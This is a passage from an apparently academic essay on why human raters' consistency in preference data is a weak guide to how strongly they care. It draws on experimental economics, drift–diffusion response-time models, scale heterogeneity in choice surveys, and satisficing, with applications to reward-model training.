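These scores measure accuracy rather than self-consistency, so the experiment can't show whether the larger bonus made anyone more consistent. It does show that people can try much harder without becoming more accurate. When the aim is estimation, a rater's effort alone is a poor reason to give her ratings more weight.

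### When stakes change the preference

In *How Real is Hypothetical?* (2024), Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues raised the pay for choices that have no correct answer. They used a pair of problems that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. In the first, a person chooses between a sum X for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of X, a 10% chance of five times X and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, she chooses between an 11% chance of X and a 10% chance of five times X.

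Many people take the certain sum in the first problem and the lottery with the larger prize in the second. This violates expected utility theory, which says that someone who takes the safer option in one problem should also take it in the other. In each problem, both options include an 89% chance of the same outcome (X in the first, nothing in the second), and under the theory a shared outcome should not affect the choice.

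The experiment was run in Kenya, with X set at either 100 shillings, worth about 80 cents, or 10,000 shillings. Participants playing for real money made only one choice each. At low stakes, 14.8% chose the safer option in the first problem and 5.1% in the second. At high stakes, the shares were 56.0% and 31.8%. According to the theory, the shares should be the same in both problems, but the difference grew from about 10 percentage points at low stakes to 24 at high stakes.

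The larger prizes must have changed people's preferences, making certainty more attractive, because noise can't explain this growth. Random errors pull choice shares towards 50%, so at high stakes they would have lowered the 56.0% and raised the 31.8%, shrinking the observed difference. In the formula, the stakes altered g as well as w.

Participants also agreed with one another less at high stakes. In the first problem, 85% chose the lottery when the prizes were small, but 56% chose the certain sum when the prizes were large. A Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled choices would put the lottery ahead by 1.75 at low stakes and the certain sum ahead by 0.24 at high stakes. The second gap is about a seventh the size of the first, although the stakes were a hundred times higher. These figures measure agreement between participants. They don't show how self-consistent anyone was, because each person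 chose only once.

Other participants only imagined the prizes. When the imagined prizes were large, 47.8% took the safer option in the first problem and 17.0% in the second. These choices were closer to those made for large real prizes than the choices made for small real prizes were. Participants who imagined large prizes also took about as long to decide as people playing for large real ones. A preference rater's pay may not reflect how much an answer would matter to the person who asked the question, but this result suggests that raters may respond to those stakes if someone describes them.

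### Where effort can find the answer

Higher pay improves accuracy in some tasks. Duffy and Smith report that it did so when people judged dots on a screen (Dean and Neligh), estimated the number of dots (Dewan and Neligh), and judged geometric shapes (Caplin, Csaba and colleagues). People could count in all three tasks. Duffy and Smith contrast these with an experiment by Bhui, in which moving dots appeared too briefly to count and pay had little effect.

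When accuracy does respond to pay, we can use the response to estimate attention costs, meaning how much money would make the effort of being more accurate worthwhile. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time for a $1 bonus and 90% of the time for a $2 bonus. With the $1 bonus, each extra percentage point of accuracy earns her 1 cent on average. She stops at 80%, so she must need more than 1 cent to make the next point worth the effort. With the $2 bonus, each point earns her 2 cents and she continues to 90%, so she must need between 1 and 2 cents for each point in between. Caplin, Csaba and colleagues (2018) build a method for estimating attention costs from this idea in *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics*, treating accuracy like a product that a firm supplies at a price.

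Higher stakes may reduce errors mainly on tasks where people can find the answer by trying harder, which would explain why the results differ. Counting the dots again will often correct a mistake, but thinking longer about the mammogram problem won't necessarily show someone how to combine the probabilities.

The same should apply to preference raters. A rater comparing two summaries for accuracy can check each one against the original article, but a rater comparing two jokes has nothing to check. If both care a lot and so work hard, the effort is more likely to make the first rater consistent. Differences in consistency among raters comparing jokes would then be weaker evidence of how much each one cares.

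### Separating effort from preference

In the lottery choices that economists usually study, nobody knows which option is right for each person, so researchers need statistical models to separate effort from preference. Moffatt (2005), in *Stochastic Choice and the Allocation of Cognitive Effort*, used people's choices to estimate each person's risk aversion, and from that how close they were to indifference on each problem. He then examined how decision time depended on this closeness, the complexity of the problem, the financial incentive and the person's experience with the task. People spent significantly longer on problems where they were close to indifference. A mistake matters least on those problems, so people do not simply spend more time when more is at stake. They may need to think for a while before they can tell that two options are close.

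Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, object that Moffatt simply assumes that decision time measures effort, and ignores effort when estimating risk preferences. They infer effort from the pattern of choices instead, using 55 choices between lotteries by each of 1,224 Canadian students in their last year of high school. In their model, the probability of choosing lottery Y over lottery X is

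P(choose Y) = E × P(prefer Y) + (1 − E) × ½.

E is the probability that the student makes enough effort to pick the lottery she prefers. Otherwise, she chooses at random. E can depend on how complex the problem is, how many problems she has already answered, and the percentage difference between the two lotteries' average payoffs. Her preference can also vary, because her aversion to risk may shift a little from one problem to the next.

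The model can separate shifts in risk aversion from lapses in effort because they produce different patterns of error. A small shift in risk aversion reverses a choice only if the student finds the two lotteries nearly equal. A lapse in effort can produce a mistake on any problem, even one where the lottery she rejects is certain to pay more. The model therefore estimates a low E for a student whose mistakes are spread across all the problems. If a student changes her mind only when she is nearly indifferent, it estimates a high E and a variable preference.

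Complexity mattered more than stakes. The median student nearly always made enough effort on the simpler problems, but only about 60% of the time on the more complex ones. Moving from the complex design to the simple one raised E by 30% for the median student, while a one-standard-deviation increase in stakes raised it by 7%. This comparison is only rough, because Belzil and Jagelka measured stakes by the difference in average payoff between the two lotteries, which mixes w with g, and they didn't vary the students' pay at random.

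The difference in effort would mislead anyone who read consistency as strength of preference. Suppose a student is equally certain which lottery she prefers in two problems, one complex and one simple. If E is 60% on the complex problem, she picks her preferred lottery 80% of the time, a log-odds of 1.39. If E is 98% on the simple problem, she picks her preferred lottery 99% of the time, a log-odds of 4.60. A Bradley–Terry fit would treat her preference as more than three times as strong on the simple problem.

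People also differ in how hard they tend to try. Belzil and Jagelka's estimates of this tendency predicted the students' scores on a numeracy test that had no consequences for them. Part of a rater's consistency may therefore reflect a general willingness to try hard when little depends on it, whatever the questions are about.

### Paying raters to agree with themselves

Liu and colleagues, whose model of repeated pairs likewise treats inattention as random choice, propose tying a rater's pay to how often her answers match. The company can't observe η, the share of pairs she attends to, but her expected agreement rate rises with it:

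agreement = ½ + (1 − δ)·η/2.

The term δ allows for an attentive rater who sometimes changes her mind. If δ is 0.02, a rater who attends to 80% of the pairs agrees with herself 89% of the time. If she attends to 95% of them, her agreement rises to 97%.

The usual alternative is for an expert to check a sample of the rater's labels, but a careful rater may disagree with the expert because her preferences differ. Liu and colleagues calculate that for three of the four preference datasets they examined, reliable checking would require 100 to 500 labels per rater, even under optimistic assumptions.

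They analyse two ways of paying a rater. One gives her a bonus if she repeats her answer on at least a set number of the repeated pairs, and the other raises her pay in proportion to the share of answers she repeats. In both, she decides how much attention to give by weighing the expected money against the effort. Luck affects how many answers she repeats, and raters who dislike uncertain pay need compensation for it, so the company does worse than if it could observe attention directly. This loss shrinks as the company adds repeated pairs, and it shrinks faster under proportional pay. With four times as many pairs, the loss falls to about a quarter under proportional pay, but only to a little under half with a bonus.

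Such pay would probably make raters more consistent. The students facing the mammogram problem often couldn't find the answer that would earn them the bonus, but a rater can earn hers by repeating whatever she said before. She could do that by memorising her answers or following an easy rule, without weighing the two options again. The model excludes this because it assumes that an inattentive rater chooses at random.

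Raters would be most tempted to use a rule on close pairs. Suppose a rater earns 10 cents for each repeated pair on which her answers match. If she favours one option only 60% of the time, her honest answers match 52% of the time, so a rule that guarantees a match earns her an extra 4.8 cents on average. If she favours one option 95% of the time, the rule earns her only about 1 cent more. Inconsistent choices on a close pair show that the two answers are nearly equal. If raters hide that inconsistency by using a rule, a reward model fitted to their labels could give very different scores to answers that they can barely rank.

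If the pay instead led every rater to concentrate fully, and nobody relied on memory or rules, consistency would become a better guide to strength of preference, because lapses of attention would no longer obscure it. It would still be a poor guide to intensity, because a rater who doesn't care how the finished system behaves would have the same financial reason to concentrate as one who cares deeply. If the indifferent rater needed the money more, she might even be more consistent.

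## Response times: equally consistent raters who differ

Two raters may each pick the same answer 88% of the time, one after a few seconds and the other after thinking for much longer. A reward model fitted to their picks would fit them the same way. A developer who also records response times can distinguish some of the possible reasons for their consistency.

### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

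The drift–diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff applied to memory in 1978, describes a choice as a running tally of evidence. Call the options x and y, since a is the usual letter for the threshold. The tally starts at 0, rises when something favours x and falls when something favours y. At time t it stands at

v·t + B(t).

The drift rate v is how fast the evidence favours x on average, and B(t) is random wandering, with a variance of t. The person chooses x if the tally reaches +a first and y if it reaches −a first. This gives

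P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va)), and mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va),

where tanh(va) is equal to the share of choices for x minus the share for y.

| Rater | Drift rate v | Threshold a | Picks the favoured option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Slow | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

The slow rater takes four times as long because her evidence is half as strong and she waits until she has twice as much. The log-odds of a choice are 2va, which is 2 for both raters, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns them the same reward gap.

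A rater might be called "decisive" because she makes up her mind quickly, or because she holds out for strong evidence and then settles firmly on an answer. The quick rater has a low threshold and is less consistent than a slower rater with the same drift rate. Holding out for strong evidence means having a high threshold, which makes a rater more consistent. Instructions or payment can shift a threshold, so it is less fixed than a personality trait such as indecisiveness.

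### Dividing out caution

A developer who records both choices and response times can work out v and a separately. Half the log-odds of the choices is va, and dividing the net share of choices, tanh(va), by the mean response time gives v/a. Multiplying va by v/a gives v², which is 1 for the fast rater and 0.25 for the slow one.

Response times are most useful when the picks are least informative. With a threshold of 2, doubling the drift rate from 2 to 4 halves the mean time but barely changes the picks, which favour x over 99.9% of the time at both rates. Response times can therefore distinguish a large gap from a very large one when a rater never changes her answer. On close pairs, the picks are more informative than the times. Doubling the drift rate from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the share for x from 60% to 69% but shortens the mean time by only 4%.

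Several methods for learning rewards build on this model. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a simplified version, with a training objective designed so that small errors in modelling the times don't bias the rewards. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that a system given only a new person's picks cannot always adapt to that person's rewards, but that adding response times makes this possible. It sets the drift rate v equal to the reward gap and fixes everyone's thresholds at ±½. The net share of choices divided by the mean time is then 2v, or twice the reward gap.

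A fixed threshold distorts the comparison when raters differ in caution. For the two raters in the table, this calculation would make the fast rater's preference look four times as strong as the slow rater's, although her drift rate is only twice as high. It would treat the slow rater's caution as a sign of weak preference.

### Signal strength is not yet caring

Even a correct estimate of the drift rate doesn't separate a rater's stakes from her skill. In the notation of σ(w·g/λ), the drift rate is w·g/λ, where λ now measures noise in the evidence, and the log-odds are 2a·w·g/λ. Response times let the developer remove a, but the developer still can't separate w from λ, just as with picks alone.

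Stakes can also affect the threshold. Gonçalves (2024), in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, assumes that people stop thinking when more evidence is no longer worth the time. Suppose both options are equally likely to be better and both mistakes are equally costly. Then the log-odds L at which a person stops satisfy

v² × (stakes / cost of time) = e^L − e^(−L) + 2L.

L is 2 for both raters in the table, so the left-hand side must be the same for both. The slow rater's v² is a quarter of the fast rater's, so her stakes, relative to the cost of her time, must be four times as high.

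Of the two raters in the table, the fast one has the stronger signal, but the slow one may care more. Or she may lose less by taking longer, for example because she is paid by the hour and the fast rater by the task. Lee and Daunizeau (2021), in *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making*, likewise assume that people put more effort into a decision when being confident about it matters more to them. Both models fit experiments in which people took longer to respond when they were paid more.

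### Recovering preferences without knowing the shape of the noise

The drift–diffusion model makes detailed assumptions about how people decide. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) ask what we can infer from response times with far fewer assumptions. They assume that a person's felt preference varies from one occasion to the next, and that she answers faster when the felt difference between the options is larger.

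Choices alone can mislead even about which option someone prefers. In one of their examples, a person chooses between 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of 20, and her attitude to risk fluctuates. She takes the certain payment 60% of the time, but she sometimes favours the lottery by a lot, so on average it is worth slightly more to her. An analyst using the usual models, which assume symmetric noise, would conclude that she prefers the certain payment.

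Response times can help guard against this mistake, because strong feelings produce quick answers. If a person chose x more often than y among the answers given before every possible cut-off time, they prefer x on average, whatever the shape of the noise. In the lottery example, the person chose the certain payment more often overall but the lottery more often among the quickest answers. The test is therefore inconclusive, and doesn't lead to the mistaken conclusion that the person prefers the payment on average.

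If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank the strength of one person's preferences. Suppose she picks x over y 80% of the time. Her felt preference for x is then below zero on 20% of occasions and, by symmetry, more than twice its average on another 20%. The latter occasions produce her fastest picks of x and make up a quarter of all her picks of x. The cutoff time for that fastest quarter is therefore how long she takes when her felt preference is exactly twice its average, and a shorter cutoff time means a stronger average preference. For a pair on which she picks her favourite 60% of the time, the cutoff is for the fastest two-thirds. Comparing her average times on the two pairs, instead of these cutoff times, could rank the preferences incorrectly.

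The cut-off test still works when response times contain extra noise, provided that the noise is independent of her preferences. The journal version, *Time Will Tell* (2021), reports that these tools also predict choices accurately on new pairs. But they need the distribution of one person's response times on a pair, which takes many repeated answers to estimate, and preference datasets rarely contain these. The ranking also requires a given felt difference to produce the same speed on every pair. Comparing two people would require the same felt difference to produce the same speed in both, which is doubtful when one reads faster or is more cautious.

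Comparing groups is less demanding than comparing individuals, since individual differences in speed may average out. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, used an online survey to confirm that faster answers go with stronger feelings, even among people who give the same answer. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, use response times to rank populations by strength of preference. But a group that reads more slowly could still seem to care less.

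### Ranking one rater's answers by speed

*ResponseRank* avoids comparing speeds between people by sorting the comparisons into groups, usually one for each rater, and ranking each group from the fastest answer to the slowest. It then trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to comparisons ranked higher in their group.

To do this, it adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of 0 at the bottom of each ranking. Suppose a rater answers two comparisons, and the reward model gives the option she picked a lead of s₁ in the faster one and s₂ in the slower one. The probability of the observed ranking is

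e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1).

Training raises this probability. If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, it is 0.49. Swapping the two gaps lowers it to 0.22, although the Bradley–Terry model assigns both cases the same probability. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

If a rater takes twice as long over everything, her ranking stays the same, so the method doesn't mistake a slow reader for someone with weak preferences. For the same reason, response times can help show which of her own preferences are stronger, but not whether she cares more than another rater does.

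The method worked with simulated raters whose speeds differed widely. Each test used 50 training comparisons between items with random features. When a drift–diffusion model generated the picks and times, *ResponseRank* predicted 77.7% of new preferences correctly, against 76.3% for the Bradley–Terry model, which doesn't use times. The correlation between the learned and true sizes of utility gaps rose from 0.50 to 0.56. Ranking everyone's times together, which ignores differences in speed, reduced accuracy to 69.9%, lower than the Bradley–Terry model's.

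Response times did not help with real raters. The data came from MultiPref, in which 227 people compared pairs of chatbot answers and each pair was judged four times. The table shows how reward models trained on these judgments did on RewardBench 2, a separate test of whether reward models give higher scores to better answers.

| What the reward model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Picks only (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
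| Picks ranked by response time | 47.2 |
| Picks ranked at random | 47.7 |
| Picks ranked by stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2 |
| Picks ranked by crowd agreement | 55.6 |

Ranking by response time did no better than ranking at random, and both did worse than using no ranking. On new pairs from MultiPref itself, ranking by time was barely more accurate than random ranking (72.4% versus 72.2%).

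The best result came from crowd agreement, which is a property of the pair rather than of one rater. It also draws on four people's judgments, whereas the Bradley–Terry model used only one per pair. But the extra judgments alone probably don't explain the improvement, because giving the Bradley–Terry model the same agreement scores raised its score by only 0.5 points.

### Reading time and answer length

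One reason for the failure may be that MultiPref's times include much more than making the choice. Raters also had to say how strong their preference was, judge each answer's helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and justify their choices. Even in a simpler task, differences in reading time could obscure differences in decision time. At 250 words a minute, an extra 100 words take 24 seconds to read, which could easily exceed the difference between an easy decision and a hard one.

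In *ResponseRank*, a typical rater's response times had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with crowd agreement, a stand-in for strength of preference. Among texts of similar length, the correlation with agreement weakened to −0.05. Length explained part of the original correlation because raters agreed slightly less about longer texts.

Adjusting for length can't fully solve the problem, because people don't read everything. A rater who sees a serious mistake in the first line may stop there, and her short response time reflects a clear preference. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either is just as quick and perfectly consistent. The drift–diffusion model would assign both a high drift rate.

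### Able people and difficult pairs

Even if a developer could time the decision alone, *ResponseRank*'s assumption that faster answers go with stronger preferences could still be wrong. The assumption holds in the drift–diffusion model if the threshold is fixed, but Gonçalves shows that it fails if people can tell how hard a problem is and adjust their threshold accordingly. The table applies his equation to five problems faced by one person, who has the same stakes and cost of time as the fast rater.

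| Drift rate | Best threshold | Picks the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 54% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 66% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 97% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 99% | 0.16 |

She answers quickly when the choice is obvious or too hard to be worth the time, and takes longest over the problem of intermediate difficulty. If she were a preference rater, *ResponseRank* would rank the pair on which she is nearly guessing (0.12) above the one on which she is almost certain (0.16).

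The same pattern complicates comparisons between people. In Gonçalves's model, effort is easier for an abler person, so she works harder and gets a higher drift rate from the same problem. Suppose her drift rate is twice that of a less able person. If his is 2, he answers in 0.43 and she answers in 0.16. If his is 0.25, he answers in 0.12 and she takes 0.44, because she can make enough progress for thinking to be worthwhile. She is more accurate in both cases. Gonçalves cites psychological studies that also found abler people faster on simple tasks and slower on complex ones.

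A developer who rewarded fast, consistent raters might therefore select the most capable raters for simple factual comparisons but not for hard ones, such as choosing between two long proofs. On hard pairs, a slow rater may be the only one trying to tell the answers apart.

Gonçalves suggests a different measure of how hard a problem is, which is how much people's choices shift when they get one extra cent for choosing a particular option. The extra cent has more effect on harder problems, where people are less sure which option is better. Paying preference raters this way would bias their labels, so the method would suit a separate set of test pairs better than the training data.

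## Stated-choice surveys: separating taste from noise

Economists who study transport, health and the environment often estimate how much people value things that have no market price, such as a shorter commute or a cleaner river, by asking them to choose between hypothetical options. Each respondent's estimated coefficients are multiplied by an unknown number, which economists call the scale. The scale is the same ratio of stakes to noise, w/λ, that can make a steady rater look like one who cares a lot.

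### Estimating tastes from hypothetical choices

In a 2004 Danish survey, people chose between two routes that differed only in travel time and cost. Each person made up to eight such choices, with different times and costs. Because the researchers set these values, they could estimate how strongly time and cost each affected people's choices.

Suppose a respondent gives each route a score of

s × (b_time × minutes + b_cost × dollars),

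and chooses between two routes with probability σ(difference in scores). The numbers b_time and b_cost are her tastes, and s is her scale. Her choices reveal only s × b_time and s × b_cost, which are her coefficients. The table shows the coefficients of two imaginary respondents, Ana and Ben, who are choosing between a slow route and one that is 15 minutes faster but costs $2 more.

| | Ana | Ben |
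|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on each minute | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Coefficient on each dollar | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Score advantage of the faster route | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Chance of choosing the faster route | 62% | 73% |
| Value of an hour saved | $12 | $12 |

Ben's coefficients are both twice Ana's. He may be half as noisy, or time and money may both matter twice as much to him. Either way, he and Ana have the same relative tastes, because both value a minute at 20 cents. If his time coefficient were twice hers but his money coefficient were the same, a difference in scale couldn't explain it, because scale multiplies both coefficients.

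In these surveys, noise includes more than inconsistent answers. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, describe people with a small scale as those whose choices depend heavily on factors outside the researcher's model. Someone who chooses routes by the scenery she imagines would look noisy to a researcher who recorded only time and cost, even if she gave the same answers every time. A consistent rater could look noisy for the same reason if she judges answers by something the reward model doesn't capture.

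### Models that give each person a scale

The heteroscedastic logit model lets the scale depend on an observed trait, such as a respondent's country. It assumes that all groups have the same tastes, and estimates how many times larger one group's coefficients are than another's. *Patient preferences do matter*, a survey of breast cancer patients in six European countries, found a significant difference in scale between Ireland and Poland, but none between Poland and the other four. As with Ana and Ben, the difference could come from noise or from stakes.

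The generalized multinomial logit model, which Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010) presented in a paper of that name, lets both scale and tastes vary from person to person for reasons the researcher can't observe. A person's coefficient on attribute k is

s × m_k + [γ + s × (1 − γ)] × d_k.

Here m_k is the average taste for the attribute, d_k is the difference between this person's taste and the average, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Many researchers set γ to 0, which reduces the coefficient to s × (m_k + d_k). They usually assume s has a lognormal distribution and d_k a normal one, and find the spreads that best fit everyone's choices. The spread of s is supposed to show how much people differ in scale, and the spread of d_k how much they differ in taste.

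### Three measurements and four unknowns

Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, accept that people differ in scale but argue that these differences can't be separated from differences in taste. Choices depend only on the product of scale and taste, so a survey can show how that product varies between people but not how much of the variation comes from each.

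Suppose that scale and tastes in the route survey all have lognormal distributions, and that scale varies independently of tastes. Ignoring the minus signs, the logarithm of a coefficient is the log of the scale plus the log of the taste. Therefore

variance of the log time coefficient = V_s + V_time,

variance of the log cost coefficient = V_s + V_cost,

covariance of the two = V_s + C,

where V_s, V_time and V_cost are the variances of log scale and the two log tastes, and C is the covariance of the log tastes. The survey supplies the three quantities on the left, but there are four unknowns on the right. An analyst can add 0.5 to V_s and subtract 0.5 from each of the others without changing any predicted choice.

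Hess and Rose fitted several models to the Danish survey, which had 17,020 choices by 2,197 people. The table compares three of these models, using variances calculated from their estimates. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

| Model | Variance of log scale | Variance of log time coefficient | Variance of log cost coefficient | Covariance | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
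| Correlated coefficients, no separate scale | – | 3.56 | 5.39 | 3.28 | −9,326.7 |
| Separate scale, uncorrelated tastes | 3.44 | 3.61 | 5.61 | 3.44 | −9,326.5 |
| Separate scale, correlated tastes | 0.01 | 3.63 | 5.63 | 3.45 | −9,323.9 |

The models fit almost equally well, and Hess and Rose attribute the small differences in fit to approximation in the calculations. Yet scale accounts for 95% of the variance in the log time coefficient in one model and less than 1% in another.

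An analyst could still mistake a better fit for evidence that people differ in scale. When Hess and Rose gave the coefficients a correlated normal distribution, adding a random scale improved the log-likelihood by 307. With lognormal distributions, the same addition improved it by only 3. Multiplying a normal distribution by a lognormal one produces a more flexible shape, and the improvement of 307 may reflect only that flexibility. Hess and Rose point out that Fiebig and colleagues made this kind of comparison, and that Greene and Hensher (2010) did too in *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?*, interpreting the results as separate estimates of scale and taste.

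A wrong assumption about scale can also distort the estimated tastes. In a model that treated everyone as identical, the estimated value of an hour of travel time was about 38 Danish kroner. When Hess and Rose let only the scale vary, the estimate fell to about 9 kroner.

They recommend explaining differences in scale with information from outside the choices, such as a measure of how engaged each respondent was with the survey. They warn that even this measure may partly reflect something else.

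### When coefficients rise and fall together

If people differ in scale, those with a large coefficient on one attribute will tend to have large coefficients on the others. But Hess and Train show why correlated coefficients don't imply that people differ in scale. Suppose that, among people choosing household appliances, the coefficients on rebates and on cheap financing have a correlation of 0.3. Some people respond strongly to both incentives, which raises the correlation, as would differences in scale. Others dislike borrowing and so want rebates instead, which lowers it. Researchers can estimate only the combined correlation from the survey, not how much each of these contributes.

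A model with five attributes has ten correlations between coefficients. The usual version of the generalized model replaces all ten with a single parameter, the spread of the scale. Hess and Train argue that this parameter captures whatever correlation exists, so a statistically significant estimate doesn't show that people differ in scale. For example, preference raters who value accuracy might also value clarity. They would respond strongly to both, and a model with one scale parameter could attribute those strong responses to greater consistency.

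Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) apply a model of this family to AI training in *MixDPO*. They use the same reward function for every comparison but draw the consistency parameter β from a distribution, which they estimate and interpret as variation in strength of preference. The estimated β varied more on PRISM, whose raters were chosen for their diverse values, than on an Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

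Hess and Train's argument implies that the extra variation in β could come from raters disagreeing about what makes an answer good. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such disagreement. In the model, a rater who likes detail and one who likes brevity can differ only in how sharply they respond to the same reward.

The method may still be useful. In one test on PRISM, an AI judge preferred the system's answers to a baseline's 51% of the time, and a version of the method raised that to 62%. But on the Anthropic data, the same version lowered the rate from 69% to 58%.

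### Which group gets a scale of 1

The heteroscedastic logit avoids random scale, but researchers must still choose one group as the baseline and set its scale to 1. *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis* (Davis, Burton and Kragt, 2019) shows that this arbitrary choice of baseline changes the reported coefficients and can lead researchers to the wrong conclusions.

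An earlier version, *Discrete choice models* (2016), simulates two groups of 5,000 people choosing between options with four attributes. Group A cared about all four. Group B was noisier and cared only about the last two. The table reports the results of one heteroscedastic logit model in two ways. Asterisks mark coefficients statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Attribute | Coefficient with A as baseline | Coefficient with B as baseline |
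|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12* | 0.04 |
| 2 | −0.12* | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.43* | 0.14* |
| 4 | −0.41* | −0.13* |

Both columns describe the same model and fit the data equally well. A researcher who reported only the first might conclude that everyone cared about all four attributes and that group B was less consistent. A statistical test would not have revealed her mistake, because it showed no sign that the groups' tastes differed once the model allowed their scales to differ. The model had counted group B's indifference to two attributes as noise. A developer could make the same mistake by treating raters who ignore an answer's tone as less reliable versions of raters who care about it.

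The same problem arose in a real survey, in which 52 members of fishing organisations in Chile picked the most and least important reasons for not monitoring their fishing grounds. Davis and colleagues fitted a model with two groups, a more consistent one that made up a quarter of the sample and a less consistent one. Three of the six reasons differed significantly from the reference reason when the baseline was the more consistent group's "most important" choices, but none did when it was the less consistent group's "least important" choices.

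The risk is greatest when the scale estimate is imprecise. If researchers knew the scale exactly, changing the baseline would multiply each coefficient and its margin of error by the same number, so the same coefficients would remain significant. An uncertain scale makes the rescaled coefficients more uncertain. Davis and colleagues reviewed 15 papers that used models that let scale differ between groups, and none discussed whether its conclusions would hold for the other groups.

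### Dividing by price

Researchers can remove the scale from one person's tastes by dividing her coefficients by her coefficient on price:

(s × b_time) / (s × b_cost) = b_time / b_cost.

The result is her willingness to pay. For both Ana and Ben it is 20 cents a minute, or $12 an hour, although Ben's coefficients are twice as large.

Dividing by price removes the noise λ, but it also removes the stakes w, because both are part of s. If everything about the journey mattered twice as much to Ben, he would still pay $12 to save an hour. Willingness to pay therefore measures how much someone wants a thing relative to money, and money matters more to some people than to others.

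*Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) models this by letting the cost coefficient depend on income. Suppose the coefficient is inversely proportional to income and Carla earns a third of what Ana earns. If a minute matters equally to both women and their choices are equally noisy, Carla's coefficients are −0.1 per minute and −1.5 per dollar, so she will pay only $4 to save an hour. A planner who adds up willingness to pay would reject a change that saves Carla an hour and costs Ana 25 minutes, because Carla's gain is worth $4 and Ana's loss is worth $5. But since a minute matters equally to both, Carla's gain is more than twice Ana's loss.

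The planner can't correct for this using choices alone. Carla's coefficients would also fit someone a third as noisy as Ana who cares as much as Ana does about a dollar and a third as much about a minute. Hess notes that researchers can distinguish the two explanations only by assuming that everyone is equally noisy. To compare Carla's interests with Ana's, the planner needs a separate judgment about how much a dollar matters at each income.

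Dividing by the price coefficient also fails when that coefficient is close to zero, because the person's calculated willingness to pay becomes enormous. Someone who ignores price altogether, perhaps because she is following a simple rule, has no finite willingness to pay.

### What could replace price in a rating task

Preference raters usually see two answers and no price. Scores from 0 to 100 may not provide a common unit either. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models, reports that some annotators spread their scores widely and others keep them close together, so ten points from one rater may mean as much as thirty from another.

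Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay for the better answer. Raters reported that this made labelling about 6–10% slower. In one test, raters also chose between two systems that differed on only three prompts. Training on the stated payments favoured the system they preferred, or one they liked equally, in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for training only on which answers they picked.

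Stated payments can therefore help to weigh one prompt against another for the same rater. But comparing payments between raters brings back the problem of Ana and Carla, because a richer rater can name larger sums for everything.

Whitfill and Slocum also tried a unit other than money. They gave one reference improvement a value of 1, and raters valued other improvements relative to it. If the reference is correcting a wrong date, a rater might value correcting a dangerous dose at 50. This fits Hess's point that any attribute can replace price. Health economists already express values in quality-adjusted life years, as Jumamyradov, Craig and Jakubczyk (2024) do in *Scale and rate heterogeneity in the EQ-5D-5L valuation*. Using a reference improvement avoids the effect of income differences, but adding up raters' values assumes that correcting the date matters equally to all of them. It may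 matter much more to a historian than to someone asking out of curiosity.

Waiting time could also stand in for a money price if raters chose between a better answer that arrives later and a worse one that arrives immediately. People differ less in how much time they have than in how much they earn, but a minute still matters more to someone in a hurry. Answer length already varies in ordinary preference data, so using it would require no new questions. But it would be a poor substitute for price because some raters like longer answers and others shorter ones, and many would have a length coefficient near zero.

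Whitfill and Slocum suggest another method for future work, which is to measure willingness to pay out of a fixed budget. A developer could give every rater 100 points to divide among the same set of comparisons. Richer raters would then have no more points than poorer ones, and each rater could show which comparisons mattered most to her. But a rater with a great deal at stake in all of them would have the same 100 points as one who barely cared about any.

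## Raters who follow an easy rule: consistency from fatigue and inattention

A tired rater can become more consistent if she stops weighing the two answers and follows an easy rule, such as picking the longer one. Her consistency then doesn't show how much she has at stake or how strongly she prefers one answer.

### Good-enough answers

Krosnick (1991), in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, calls this behaviour satisficing, a term he borrowed from Herbert Simon. To answer a survey question thoroughly, a person works out what it means, searches her memory, combines what she finds into a judgment, and picks the response that fits. In weak satisficing she does all of this less carefully. In strong satisficing she skips the memory search and the judgment, and picks a response that looks defensible.

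Krosnick's later review, *Survey Research*, lists three conditions that make satisficing more likely: a difficult task, low ability and low motivation. Motivation falls with fatigue and depends on how much the topic matters to the person. So a rater who cares little about a question is more likely to follow an easy rule, which may make her more consistent than a rater who cares a lot.

Some of the response patterns Krosnick describes are very consistent, such as taking the first reasonable option, endorsing the status quo or giving everything the same score. Another, choosing at random, is very inconsistent. When people see the options on a page or screen, satisficing favours the ones near the top, because people start there and stop once they have thought of a reason or two in favour. In Krosnick's review, every study of visual presentation that found an order effect found one in this direction.

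*Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* predicts that satisficing will artificially raise the consistency of answers to related survey questions. Researchers often treat this consistency as a sign of good measurement.

### From 62.5% to 100%

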